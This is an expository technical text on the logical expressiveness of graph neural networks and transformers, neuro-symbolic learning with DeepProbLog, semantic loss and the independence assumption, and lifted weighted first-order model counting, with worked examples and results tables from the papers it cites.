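### Six people in a ring

One graph has six people in a ring, each a friend of the two next to them. Another has two separate triangles of friends. This formula, which uses three variables, tells them apart:

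∃y ∃z (Friends(x,y) ∧ Friends(y,z) ∧ Friends(z,x))

The formula means that x lies on a triangle, which is true of all six people in the triangles and of nobody in the ring. But if all twelve people start with the same vector h, a network gives them all the same answer, so it is right about exactly half of them. Each person has two neighbors with vector h, so AGG receives {h, h} everywhere, and a readout receives six copies of h in both graphs. COM therefore has identical inputs for all twelve people and gives identical outputs, and the same happens in every later layer. This is true for any choice of functions and weights.

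This is an instance of the Weisfeiler-Leman test, a method from 1968 for checking whether two graphs could be the same apart from the names of their nodes. It colors the nodes by their labels and then recolors them in rounds. After each round, two nodes share a color only if they shared one before and their neighbors had the same colors in the same numbers. If the test gives two nodes the same color, every plain message-passing network classifies them alike. An older theorem, which Barceló and colleagues also use, shows that two nodes of a graph get the same color exactly when they satisfy the same C² formulas. In a graph containing both the ring and the triangles, every node gets the same color, so no C² formula can express "x lies on a triangle" either.

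A designer who needs to detect triangles can compute them beforehand and supply the result as an extra node label, or use a network that keeps vectors for pairs or triples of nodes. Numbering the nodes also lets the network distinguish nodes it would otherwise treat alike, but its answer should not depend on which node gets which number. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) studies networks with this property.

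The test only shows which nodes a network can tell apart. This is weaker than showing which formulas a single network computes correctly on graphs of every size, so the test does not establish that networks with readouts and C² have the same power.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Hauke and Wałęga (2025) answered the open question about readouts in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, proving that these networks compute some first-order properties that C² cannot express. Their example for directed graphs is a strict linear order, which is a ranking without ties. The usual definition has three parts: nobody ranks above themselves, any two people are comparable, and if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z. The last part needs three variables, and no C² formula can replace it.

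A network can get around this by counting. In a ranking of four people, the people rank above 3, 2, 1 and 0 others respectively. Hauke and Wałęga show that if a finite relation has the first two properties, the third holds whenever these numbers are all different. A C² formula can count only up to the largest number written in it, while a sum has no such limit.

Their network used unusual functions, such as powers of ten, so it was unclear whether ordinary architectures could do the same. Funk and Kojelis resolved this with a network that uses only sums and standard layers. It checks whether a graph with n nodes has n(n − 1)/2 edges and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 two-step paths, which is true only of strict linear orders. For three people, a ranking has three edges and one two-step path (from the top through the middle to the bottom). Reversing the edge from top to bottom produces a cycle, which still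 has three edges but three two-step paths. The network can compute all of these numbers by adding. For example, it gets n by counting the nodes and n² by summing n over all nodes.

Both papers extend the result to undirected graphs, but this doesn't help with the ring and the triangles. The number of variables therefore doesn't determine which formulas a neural network can compute.

Funk and Kojelis also found conditions that restore an exact match. If every node has at most a fixed number of neighbors, as in molecules or road networks, the first-order properties that readout networks compute are exactly those of graded modal logic plus "at least k nodes in the whole graph satisfy φ". The same is true if AGG ignores repetitions beyond a fixed number, even when the readout does not. The extra power therefore comes from combining unlimited local counts with unlimited global ones. Without such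 limits, it is still unknown which logic exactly matches readout networks.

### Strings as structures

Transformers, the architecture of current language models, take strings as input. To compare them with formulas, researchers treat a string as a structure whose objects are its positions. The string "abb" has the domain {1, 2, 3}. The predicate A(x), "position x holds an a", is true of 1, B(x) is true of 2 and 3, and x < y has its usual meaning. The formula ∃x ∃y (x < y ∧ A(x) ∧ B(y)) then means that some a comes before some b. These objects are positions in a text, not the people it is about. The resulting theorems concern patterns in strings and do not show how accurately language models answer logic questions.

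Each layer of a transformer uses attention. For every position, it computes weights on other positions and takes a weighted average of their vectors. Masking restricts attention to earlier positions. What a transformer can compute depends heavily on how theorists model the weights and how many bits they allow for each number.

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) studies transformers with hard attention, which puts all the weight on one position and breaks ties toward the left or the right. If masking also excludes the current position and the transformers have no other information about positions, they compute exactly the formulas of first-order logic with order. Such a transformer can check that a string consists of repetitions of "ab", because a head that breaks ties to the right picks out the symbol just before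 the current one. It cannot check that a string of a's has even length, because first-order logic cannot express this property, with or without order.

Real transformers use soft attention, which spreads the weight over many positions. Averaging over n positions requires a number as small as 1/n, so Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of n. They proved that for every such transformer there is an equivalent sentence of first-order logic with majority quantifiers, where Mx φ(x) means that at least half of the positions satisfy φ. (The logic also allows simple arithmetic on positions.) Their example describes some number of a's followed by equally many b's:

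Mx A(x) ∧ Mx B(x) ∧ ¬∃x ∃y (A(x) ∧ B(y) ∧ y < x)

The sentence is true for "aaaabbbb" because four of the eight positions hold an a, four hold a b, and no b comes before an a. It is false for "aaabbbbb" because only three positions, fewer than half, hold an a.

This result is only an upper bound. Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences with majority quantifiers have no equivalent transformer. People often overlook the difference between an upper bound and an equivalence. For example, *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) lists transformers as equivalent to first-order logic with majority and readout networks as equivalent to C². The transformer result covers only one direction, and Hauke and Wałęga have disproved the equivalence between readout networks and C².

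### Transformers with a fixed number of bits

Actual hardware uses a fixed number of bits per number, so *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) analyzes soft attention at fixed precision, with the same strict masking and no position information. These transformers can compute exactly the formulas in a small fragment of first-order logic that has two variables and whose quantifiers reach only toward earlier positions. The fragment can express "there is an a somewhere before x" but not "there is an a immediately before x", which would need a third variable to rule out anything in between. These transformers are weaker than the ones with hard attention because soft attention gives equally good positions equal weight, so it cannot pick out the nearest one.

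One might expect these limits to matter only for absurdly long inputs. By Merrill and Sabharwal's calculation, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can spread attention evenly over more than 10⁴⁰ tokens. But Li and Cotterell trained 32-bit transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols, tested them on lengths from 41 to 500, and still found the predicted pattern. They compared them with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a stored state. These are the best results over 15 runs, with five random seeds and three learning rates:

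| Property of the string | In the fragment? | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a given symbol | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Ends with a given symbol | No | 64.8% | 100% |
| Brackets balance and nest at most two deep | No | 83.4% | 100% |
| The number of 1s is even | No | 52.1% | 100% |

The LSTM's scores show that the training data were sufficient. The explanation for the transformer's failure in the last row depends on the assumptions made about transformers. Yang and colleagues cite a soft-attention transformer, built by hand under more generous assumptions, that computes whether the number of 1s is even. Under those assumptions, the failure comes from training and not from a limit on what transformers can express.

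Most current language models represent position with rotary encodings, which rotate vectors by angles that depend on position. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, proved that if the rotations repeat after a fixed number of positions, the transformer gains predicates for the remainder when a position is divided by m. It can then recognize strings of even length, but still not strings with an even number of 1s, because the new predicates depend on positions, not symbols. In standard models, the rotations never repeat. These models instead gain the ability to look back a fixed number of steps, but only up to a length that depends on the precision.

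*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) reports that every fixed-precision transformer has an equivalent formula in temporal logic, another notation for first-order properties of strings, but that the formula may be exponentially larger than the transformer. A formula that large may be unreadable, and extracting usable rules from a trained network, including a graph network, is a different problem from showing that an equivalent formula exists.

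### What intermediate steps add

All of these results concern transformers that answer without writing intermediate text. Language models usually write such text first, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. For the string 1011, a model could write after each symbol whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even: odd, odd, even, odd. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new symbol, so the model never has to process the whole string at once.

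The gain depends on the number of steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, summarize the results for an input of length n and log n bits of precision:

- With about log n steps, transformers stay within first-order logic with majority quantifiers.
- With a number of steps polynomial in n, they can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. (This result assumes that attention averages over the best-scoring positions.)
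- With no limit on the number of steps, they can simulate any computer program.

On ordered structures, polynomial time corresponds to first-order logic with a form of recursion. This logic, like Datalog, can define reachability, and a model with enough steps can derive the Reach atoms one at a time. Kolaitis and Sengupta list it as an open question whether polynomial time contains more than first-order logic with majority, though most researchers believe it does. No transformer can decide every first-order entailment, even with unlimited steps, because Church and Turing's result applies to it too.

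### Expressible, learned and correct on larger inputs

Training may fail to find weights that compute a formula, even when a theorem proves that such weights exist. A perfect test score does not prove that training has found them.

The negative theorems are easier to check. Barceló and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 graphs to recognize "x is red and some node is blue". On line-shaped graphs, a single layer with a readout scored 1.000, while plain message passing with seven layers reached 0.892 even on its training data. Only about 20 percent of the nodes belonged to the true class, so always answering "no" would score about 0.8. On random graphs, where distances are shorter, seven layers reached 0.967. The extra expressive power of readouts helps only if the task needs it, and they brought no benefit on a real dataset of protein interactions, where plain networks scored 97.5 and readout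 networks 95.4 on the F1 measure of accuracy.

Transformers do not always learn what they can express, as Jerad and colleagues found when they compared two position encodings. They proved that repeating rotary encodings and repeating sinusoidal encodings, which add position features to the input vectors, give transformers the same expressive power, so both kinds of transformer can recognize strings of a's of even length. They trained each kind on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it on lengths from 41 to 500. The best rotary run scored 1.00 and the best sinusoidal run 0.50, no better than guessing. Since both kinds can recognize these strings in theory, the difference must come from training. Jerad and colleagues suggest that later layers overwrite the sinusoidal features more easily, but they did not test this.

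Another of Barceló and colleagues' experiments shows the same gap between familiar and larger inputs. The networks had to decide whether the number of blue nodes not connected to a node x was within a given range. A three-layer network with one readout at the end scored 1.000 on the training graphs and on new graphs of similar size, but 0.825 on bigger ones. The two-layer version scored 1.000 on all three sets. The three-layer network had learned something other than the formula, but this showed only on the bigger graphs.

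## Training a network through exact probabilistic inference

A designer who already knows a formula can write it down and leave only its predicates for a network to learn. A predicate is called neural if a neural network computes its truth or probability of truth. Training such a network usually requires a label for every input, such as "this image shows a 3". Exact probabilistic inference allows training on labels for conclusions instead, because the probability of a conclusion is a differentiable function of the network's outputs.

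*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language based on this idea, extending ProbLog, an older language for logic programs whose facts have probabilities. One of the paper's tests, digit addition, has since become a standard benchmark. Each input is a pair of handwritten digits from MNIST, a widely used image dataset, labelled only with the digits' sum.

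### From a rule to a gradient

The program for digit addition has two lines, given here in the notation of the extended paper, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*:

`nn(m_digit, [X], Y, [0,...,9]) :: digit(X,Y).`

`addition(Image1,Image2,Sum) :- digit(Image1,D1), digit(Image2,D2), Sum is D1+D2.`

The first line declares the neural predicate digit(X,Y), meaning "image X shows the digit Y", and specifies its network (m_digit), its input and its ten possible outputs. The network computes a score for each digit, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the second line, ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". The variables stand for any image or number, so one rule and one network cover every pair of images. A predicate that is either true or false of its input has a shorter form, such as `nn(m_smokes,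 [X]) :: smokes(X)`, where the network estimates from a photograph the probability that a person smokes.

Suppose image A is a 3 with probability 0.7 and a 5 with probability 0.3, according to the network, and image B is a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 2 with probability 0.4. The label is 7. Training then works like this:

1. Declare the neural predicates, as in the first line.
2. Write the rules, as in the second.
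3. Ground the rules for the query addition(A,B,7). Working backward from the query leaves only eight instances, from 0 + 7 to 7 + 0. The program also runs the network on both images to get the probabilities.
4. Compile the ground rules into a circuit, which is a graph of additions and multiplications with the network's probabilities at the bottom.
5. Evaluate the circuit. Only two of the eight instances have a probability above zero here, 3 + 4 with 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and 5 + 2 with 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The probability that the sum is 7 is therefore 0.54.
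6. Compute the loss, −log 0.54 or about 0.62, and send its gradient back through the circuit and into the network.

In the last step, each node of the circuit stores a probability and its derivatives. An addition node adds both parts, and a multiplication node multiplies the probabilities and uses the product rule for the derivatives. The circuit yields derivatives with respect to the network's outputs, and ordinary backpropagation uses them to compute the derivatives with respect to the network's weights, so neither the circuit nor the network depends on how the other works internally.

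### How the sum trains the digit classifier

Write a₃ for the probability that A is a 3, and so on. The probability of the label is P = a₃b₄ + a₅b₂, so the gradient of its logarithm for each digit of A is:

- for 3: b₄ / P = 0.6 / 0.54, or about 1.11
- for 5: b₂ / P = 0.4 / 0.54, or about 0.74

Both gradients are positive, because raising either probability on its own would make a sum of 7 more likely. But the softmax function makes the probabilities for A add up to 1, so one can rise only if another falls. The derivative of log P with respect to a digit's score is the digit's probability × (its gradient − 1). This is 0.7 × (1.11 − 1) ≈ 0.08 for the 3 and 0.3 × (0.74 − 1) ≈ −0.08 for the 5. A training step therefore raises the score of 3 and lowers the score of 5.

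The same result follows from conditional probability. Given that the sum is 7, image A is a 3 with probability 0.42 / 0.54, or about 0.78, and training moves the network's 0.7 toward that value. Image B is a 4 with the same conditional probability, but the network gave it 0.6, so the correction is larger.

If an untrained network gives every digit a probability of 0.1, training on a pair whose sum is 7 lowers the scores of 8 and 9, which are impossible, and raises the other eight equally. Other sums are more informative. A sum of 0 means that both digits are 0, and a sum of 18 means that both are 9. Once the network recognizes zeros, a pair that contains a 0 and has a sum of 1 gives it an example of a 1. All pairs train the same classifier, so what it learns from the easy sums helps with the ambiguous ones.

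### Why circuits make counting fast, and why they can be huge

Digit addition hides a difficulty, because its cases exclude each other: an image can't be both a 3 and a 5. ProbLog's standard example does not have this property. A burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, either one sets off an alarm, and Mary, who hears the alarm with probability 0.5, calls if she does. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 would give the alarm a probability of 0.3, which is too high because it counts the structures with both events twice. Knowledge compilation rewrites the formula so that this cannot happen:

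burglary ∨ (¬burglary ∧ earthquake)

This gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and Mary calls with probability 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14.

Two properties of the rewritten formula make the arithmetic correct. Determinism means that the branches of an "or" are never true together, so their probabilities can be added. Decomposability means that the branches of an "and" share no atoms, so their probabilities can be multiplied. Without decomposability, Smokes(a) ∧ Smokes(a) would get 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 instead of 0.6. A circuit with both properties, and with negation only on single atoms, is in deterministic decomposable negation normal form, or d-DNNF. One pass from bottom to top gives the exact weighted model count in time linear in the size of the circuit. DeepProbLog compiles to sentential decision diagrams, a type of d-DNNF that is also easy to combine and negate.

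However, the circuit may be very large. Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, because it can be used to count the solutions of any propositional formula. If each of n atoms has probability 1/2, every structure has weight 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying the formula's probability by 2ⁿ gives the number of structures that satisfy it. No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Since evaluating a given circuit is fast, in hard cases the compilation must take a long time or produce a very large circuit.

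A compiler can pick an atom and work out what remains of the formula if the atom is true and if it is false. If different choices leave the same remainder, the circuit needs only one copy of it. If the remainders all differ, their number can double with each atom. For example, 10,000 pairs of four-digit numbers (allowing leading zeros) sum to 9,999, and a program that lists them needs a branch for each. A program that adds column by column needs to track only whether the carry is 0 or 1, so its circuit grows roughly in proportion to the number of digits. Derkinderen and colleagues caution that not every problem has such a shortcut.

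A compiled circuit can be reused across examples. The circuit for a pair of single digits depends only on the label, so 19 circuits, one for each possible sum, cover the whole training set. Manhaeve and colleagues measured about 0.01 seconds per example for grounding and compiling these circuits, and 0.002 seconds for running the network and the circuit. For their largest program, a simplified poker game, these steps took 1.3 and 0.05 seconds.

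### What the rule is worth in data

Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a conventional image network that chooses directly among the 19 sums. These are the average accuracies on test pairs:

| Training pairs | Conventional network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

DeepProbLog's advantage grows as data become scarce. It has to learn only ten digits, while the conventional network has to learn 100 combinations of digits. But only DeepProbLog received the definition of addition, so the table measures how much data a correct rule can replace. With 300 pairs, DeepProbLog's accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

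Because the classifier is separate from the rule, it can be reused with a different rule. Manhaeve and colleagues took the network trained on single digits, changed the program to add two-digit numbers, and reached 93.4 percent accuracy without further training. Training on 15,000 two-digit examples gave 95.2 percent, compared with 60.9 percent for the conventional network. In another experiment, a neural predicate in a sorting program decided whether to swap two neighboring numbers. After training on lists of only two numbers, the program sorted lists of 64 without error.

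A program can also model errors in its training labels. When the experimenters replaced 80 percent of the sums with random ones, the original DeepProbLog program scored 46.4 percent and the conventional network 8.8 percent. Extending the program to allow for random labels raised its score to 73.2 percent, and it estimated the share of corrupted labels at 80.3 percent.

Training can still fail when the gradients are exact. In the poker experiment, the network had to learn to recognize four kinds of cards from the probabilities of winning, losing and drawing. Four of ten runs failed, some because the network confused queens with aces throughout. A classifier can also produce correct sums from wrong digits, an error that accuracy on sums does not reveal.

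### More digits and faster hardware

DeepLog, the framework of Derkinderen and colleagues, separates the description of a neuro-symbolic model from its computation. A designer states the formula, the kind of logic and the source of each atom's value, and the software turns all of this into circuits that run inside PyTorch, a common library for neural networks. A component called KLay evaluates the circuits layer by layer, which suits graphics processors (GPUs). To measure the gain, Derkinderen and colleagues reimplemented DeepProbLog's digit addition. The times are per query, without compilation:

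| Digits in each number | Original DeepProbLog, CPU | DeepLog, CPU | DeepLog, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 ms | 0.041 ms | 0.0015 ms |
| 3 | 132 ms | 2.4 ms | 0.15 ms |
| 4 | – | 196 ms | 54 ms |

On a CPU, DeepLog is about 850 times faster than the original for two-digit numbers, so much of the original's slowness came from its implementation, which handled examples one at a time instead of in batches. A GPU makes DeepLog another 27 times faster for two digits, but less than 4 times faster for four. The GPU also does not change how running time grows with the number of digits. Going from three digits to four multiplies the GPU time by about 350.

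A better encoding helps more than better hardware. With the column-by-column program, the time per batch rose only from 5.2 milliseconds for one-digit numbers to 6.1 milliseconds for ten-digit numbers. Accuracy on ten-digit numbers was 85 percent, although each sum depends on 20 images. A plain network took about 0.4 milliseconds per batch but got no sums right for numbers with four or more digits.

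Other kinds of rules can be slower than addition. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, compared DeepProbLog with two other systems, Scallop and DomiKnowS, on four tasks. One was to answer whether an image shows a red shape above a blue circle, which is a formula with two existential quantifiers:

∃x ∃y (Red(x) ∧ Blue(y) ∧ Circle(y) ∧ Above(x,y))

DeepProbLog took 364 milliseconds per test image, DomiKnowS 61 and Scallop 23. On digit addition, all three took between 2 and 4 milliseconds. The difference probably arises because several pairs of objects can satisfy the formula at once, so the cases overlap, unlike those in addition. DeepProbLog also used 3.8 gigabytes of memory on a toy task about people and their workplaces, while Scallop used 0.3. The calculations were not equally exact, since Scallop can keep only the most probable proofs.

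### Rules in the loss and rules in the output

DeepProbLog treats a rule as a definition, so the network supplies the conditions and the program computes the conclusion. A rule can also act as a constraint on things the network predicts separately, which gives different probabilities. Suppose again that Alice smokes with probability 0.6 and Bob, independently, with probability 0.3, and that Alice is a friend of Bob. As a definition, the smokers rule gives Bob a second way to become a smoker, so his probability rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72 and Alice's remains 0.6. The earlier calculation, which conditioned on the rule as a constraint, gave about 0.52 for Bob and 0.31 for Alice.

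Semantic loss, a term that Jingyi Xu and colleagues coined in 2018, is a training loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that a network's outputs satisfy a constraint. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, illustrate it with a traffic light whose red and green lights are never on together. If a network gives red a probability of 0.8 and green 0.6, both are on with probability 0.48. The constraint holds with probability 0.52, so the loss is −log 0.52, or about 0.65. A gradient descent step on this loss lowers both probabilities. The calculation needs no labels, so designers often add semantic loss to the usual loss to use unlabeled data. According to *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024), semantic loss is limited to propositional logic, while DeepProbLog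 has a first-order language. A quantified constraint therefore has to be grounded before semantic loss can be applied.

Derkinderen and colleagues tested both uses of rules on digit addition with the same software. These are median accuracies over ten runs, with the program that lists all pairs:

| Digits in each number | Rule computes the sum | Rule only in the loss | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
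| 1 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 95.6% | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 0.04% | 0.0% |

When the rule appears only in the loss, the network still has to do the addition at test time, and the number of possible sums grows tenfold with each digit. If the rule computes the sum instead, nearly all the errors come from misread digits, so an accuracy of 97.9 percent on two images implies about 0.979⁴, or 91.9 percent, on eight. The advantage of semantic loss is that predictions are as fast as with the network alone, because the circuit is needed only in training.

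A network with a low semantic loss on its training data can still violate the constraint on new inputs. A constraint layer prevents this by changing the network's output. One method is to remove every structure that breaks the constraint and rescale the weights of the others to sum to 1. For the traffic light, red alone has a weight of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, green alone 0.12 and neither 0.08. Dividing by their total of 0.52 gives probabilities of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15, and the probability that both lights are on is exactly zero. CCN+, a framework that Sinha and colleagues describe, places a requirement layer on top of a network so that its output complies with formulas of propositional logic, and adapts the training loss to match.

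The rescaling method's guarantee applies to complete structures. If exactly one of three lights must be on, and each is equally likely to be the one, then each light is more likely to be off than on. A program that picks the more probable value for each light separately will report that all three are off, which breaks the constraint. To satisfy the constraint, the program has to choose or sample a whole structure.

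The guarantee also does not cover whether the outputs describe the input correctly. Derkinderen and colleagues note that rule satisfaction is conditional on the network's predictions. If the network classifies a 3 as a 5, the program adds correctly but returns the wrong sum. A traffic light system with a constraint layer never reports red and green together, but it can still report green when the light is red, which may be the more important error for safety.

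### The assumption that outputs are independent

The calculations above multiply the network's probabilities, for example 0.7 × 0.6 for a 3 and a 4. This is correct only if the two outputs are independent given the images. Most systems of this kind assume independence because it simplifies the computation. The network then supplies only n probabilities for n true-or-false atoms, instead of one for each of the 2ⁿ structures.

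Van Krieken and colleagues object that assuming independent outputs makes networks overconfident. Suppose a camera image shows that exactly one of two lights, red and green, is on, but not which one. The right answer is 0.5 for red alone and 0.5 for green alone. With independent outputs, giving each light a probability of 0.5 also gives a probability of 0.25 to both being on, which the constraint forbids. The semantic loss reaches its minimum only if the probability of red or the probability of green is zero, so training pushes the network toward a certainty that the image does not justify. They prove that, in general, independent outputs satisfy a constraint with certainty only if they fix some atoms as true or false and those values alone make the constraint true.

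They also show that the best solutions are often disconnected, which makes training harder. In digit addition with the label 7, "3 and 4" is one solution and "5 and 2" is another. Halfway between them, each of the four digits has probability 0.5, and the probability of the label drops from 1 to 0.5. Gradient descent can't cross from one solution to the other without first increasing the loss on that example.

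Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, reply that the bias comes from training only on examples that satisfy the constraint. They represented each light by an MNIST image, a 1 for on and a 0 for off, and trained independent classifiers for the two lights on 3,200 pairs, labeled only as obeying or violating the constraint. The classifiers learned to recognize all four combinations when the training data included both permitted and forbidden pairs, but when it included only permitted pairs, they classified both lights as off whatever the images showed. A single network with one output for each combination, which does not assume independence, did worse than the independent classifiers. It gave most of the probability to the same output for all three permitted combinations.

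Digit addition works even though Manhaeve and colleagues trained mostly on true statements, because the 19 possible sums exclude each other. Raising the probability of 7 lowers the probability of the others, so each label also acts as a negative example for the other 18 sums. A constraint that is true of every training example provides no such contrast.

Faronius and Dos Martires add that independent facts can produce dependent conclusions if the program contains more such facts. Derkinderen and colleagues demonstrate the method with a burglary and an earthquake, and it also works for the traffic light. The designer replaces the output for green with two outputs, "green if red is on" and "green if red is off", and adds rules that select the one that applies. If red has probability 0.5 and the two new outputs have probabilities 0 and 1, the program correctly gives 0.5 to red alone and 0.5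 to green alone.

*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) accepts that extra facts remove the limit, but points out that benchmarks come with fixed programs and nobody adds such facts to them. It also argues that the traffic light experiment was too easy, because its labels left only one way to interpret the images. In the paper's own experiment, each image shows a 0 or a 1, and the label states whether the two digits in a pair differ. All 20 runs with independent outputs learned to predict the label, but 11 read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. The data can't settle which reading is right, so a well-calibrated network should give each a probability of 0.5. Independent outputs can't do this, since they would then give "same" and "different" equal probability for every pair. A network with one output per combination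 did learn the even split, but only with a loss that rewards spreading probability over all the combinations that fit the label.

Both sides are right about different cases. If each image shows clearly what it contains and the labels allow only one interpretation, every atom has a definite correct value, and independent outputs can express that. The independence assumption does harm when part of the scene is hidden or the labels fit several interpretations. A designer can then add facts for the dependencies that matter, but not for all of them, because a completely general distribution over n atoms needs 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities, which is more than a million for 20 atoms.

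## Using quantifiers to count without listing every case

Grounding a formula turns Smokes(a) and Smokes(b) into separate atoms and loses the information that the smokers rule treats Alice and Bob alike. Lifted inference works on the quantified formula instead and counts interchangeable people as a group. The answer is just as exact, but the calculation can be exponentially shorter.

### The smokers rule in n + 1 terms

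Suppose k of n people smoke. As in the three-person example of the first section, the k(n − k) friendships from a smoker to a non-smoker must be absent, which leaves n² − k(n − k) free. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k people from n, so the number of structures that satisfy the rule is the sum, for k from 0 to n, of

C(n,k) × 2^(n² − k(n − k))

For three people, this gives 512 + 384 + 384 + 512 = 1,792 of the 4,096 structures, as before. For ten people, the sum has 11 terms, while a list of all structures would have 2¹¹⁰ rows. About 2.6 × 10³⁰ structures satisfy the rule, or 0.2 percent of the total. The strict rule also leaves less variety in who smokes in the larger group. Either everybody smokes or nobody does in 98 percent of the structures that satisfy it, compared with 57 percent for three people.

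Van den Broeck and Davis, in *Conditioning in First-Order Knowledge Compilation and Lifted Probabilistic Inference*, compile this rule into a first-order circuit. It resembles the circuits for ground formulas, but one of its "or" nodes ranges over all possible sets of smokers, so the circuit is the same size for ten people as for a million.

### Counting by cells

Weighted first-order model counting generalizes this calculation. It is weighted model counting for a quantified formula, with one weight for all the true ground atoms of a predicate and another for all the false ones. Kůla, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Tractable Weighted First-Order Model Counting with Bounded Treewidth Binary Evidence*, describe the standard algorithm for formulas of the form ∀x ∀y ψ(x,y), where ψ has no quantifiers:

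1. List the cells, also called 1-types. A cell fixes the truth value of every atom that involves only one person, here Smokes(x) and Friends(x,x).
2. For each pair of cells, add up the weights of the permitted ways to fill in the atoms between two people from those cells.
3. For each way to divide n people among the cells by number, multiply the weights of the people and of the pairs, and then multiply by the number of ways to assign individuals to the cells.
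4. Add the results.

In symbols, if kᵢ people are in cell i, wᵢ is the weight of a person in that cell and rᵢⱼ is the weight for a pair from cells i and j, each division contributes

n! / (k₁! ... kₚ!) × ∏ᵢ wᵢ^kᵢ × ∏ᵢ rᵢᵢ^(kᵢ(kᵢ − 1)/2) × ∏ᵢ<ⱼ rᵢⱼ^(kᵢkⱼ)

The smokers rule has four cells, but whether people are their own friends doesn't affect whether the rule holds, so we can merge the cells into two, smokers and non-smokers, each with a weight of 2. Two smokers have four permitted combinations of friendships between them, as do two non-smokers. A smoker and a non-smoker have two, because only the friendship from the non-smoker to the smoker is optional. With one smoker among three people, the product is 3 × 2³ × 4 × 2² = 384, as in the sum above.

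The algorithm works because different pairs of people share no atoms once the cells are fixed, so the choices for each pair are independent. A rule with three variables can break this independence. For example, "friends of friends are friends" connects the choices for Alice and Bob, Bob and Carol, and Alice and Carol.

Existential quantifiers need an extra step, called Skolemization. To count the structures in which everyone is a friend of someone, we introduce a predicate HasFriend with weight 1 when true and −1 when false, and replace the formula with ∀x ∀y (Friends(x,y) → HasFriend(x)). If x is a friend of someone, HasFriend(x) must be true and contributes 1. Otherwise, it can be true or false, and the weights 1 and −1 cancel. The count for n people is (2ⁿ − 1)ⁿ, which gives the 343 friendship patterns found earlier for three people.

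Soft rules from Markov logic fit in too. Beame, Gribkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting*, explain how to replace a soft rule with a strict one and an extra predicate. For a smokers rule that multiplies a structure's weight by 3 for each ground instance it satisfies, the strict version is:

∀x ∀y (Exempt(x,y) ∨ (Smokes(x) ∧ Friends(x,y) → Smokes(y)))

Exempt has weight 1/2 when true and 1 when false. A pair that satisfies the original rule contributes 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, and a pair that breaks it contributes 1/2, so the ratio is still 3 to 1. If this is the only rule, structures in which everybody or nobody smokes have 43 percent of the total weight for three people and 73 percent for ten. A weight learned from a small group can therefore have a much stronger effect in a large one.

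### Where polynomial time ends

A class of formulas is domain-liftable if, for each fixed formula in the class and fixed weights, an algorithm can compute the count in time polynomial in the number of objects. Between 2011 and 2014, Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that the class of all two-variable formulas is domain-liftable. Ondřej Kuželka extended the result to counting quantifiers, such as "exactly two", in 2021.

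Counting is hard in general for sentences with three variables. Beame and colleagues proved that counting the models of some three-variable sentence is #P₁-complete, even when every weight is 1. #P₁ is the version of #P for problems whose only input is a number written in tally marks, here the number of objects. A polynomial-time method for that sentence would give one for every problem in #P₁, which most researchers consider unlikely. But some formulas with more variables remain easy, including certain database queries whose joins form no cycles.

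Polynomial-time counting can also be slow. Five one- or two-place predicates give up to 32 cells, and there are about 1.1 billion ways to divide ten people among 32 cells. Beame and colleagues show that counting is #P-complete even with two variables if the formula is part of the input instead of fixed. Lifting therefore helps most with a few short rules about many objects.

### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

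Earlier algorithms handled counting quantifiers by first translating them into other constraints, which made the calculation much longer. *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic* (Sun, Klipfel and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that counts directly, adding people one at a time. For "everyone has exactly two friends", it records how many people in each cell have zero, one or two friends so far, but not which people. If everyone must have exactly five friends and friendship is mutual, this lowers the exponent in the bound on running time from roughly 36 to 12. With a limit of 10,000 seconds per run, two older methods handled at most 35 and 44 people on this problem, while the new one handled substantially larger groups.

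Sun and colleagues also proved that counting still takes polynomial time with quantifiers such as "an even number of", which ordinary first-order logic cannot express. To handle "an even number of", the algorithm only needs to record whether each person's number of friends so far is odd or even.

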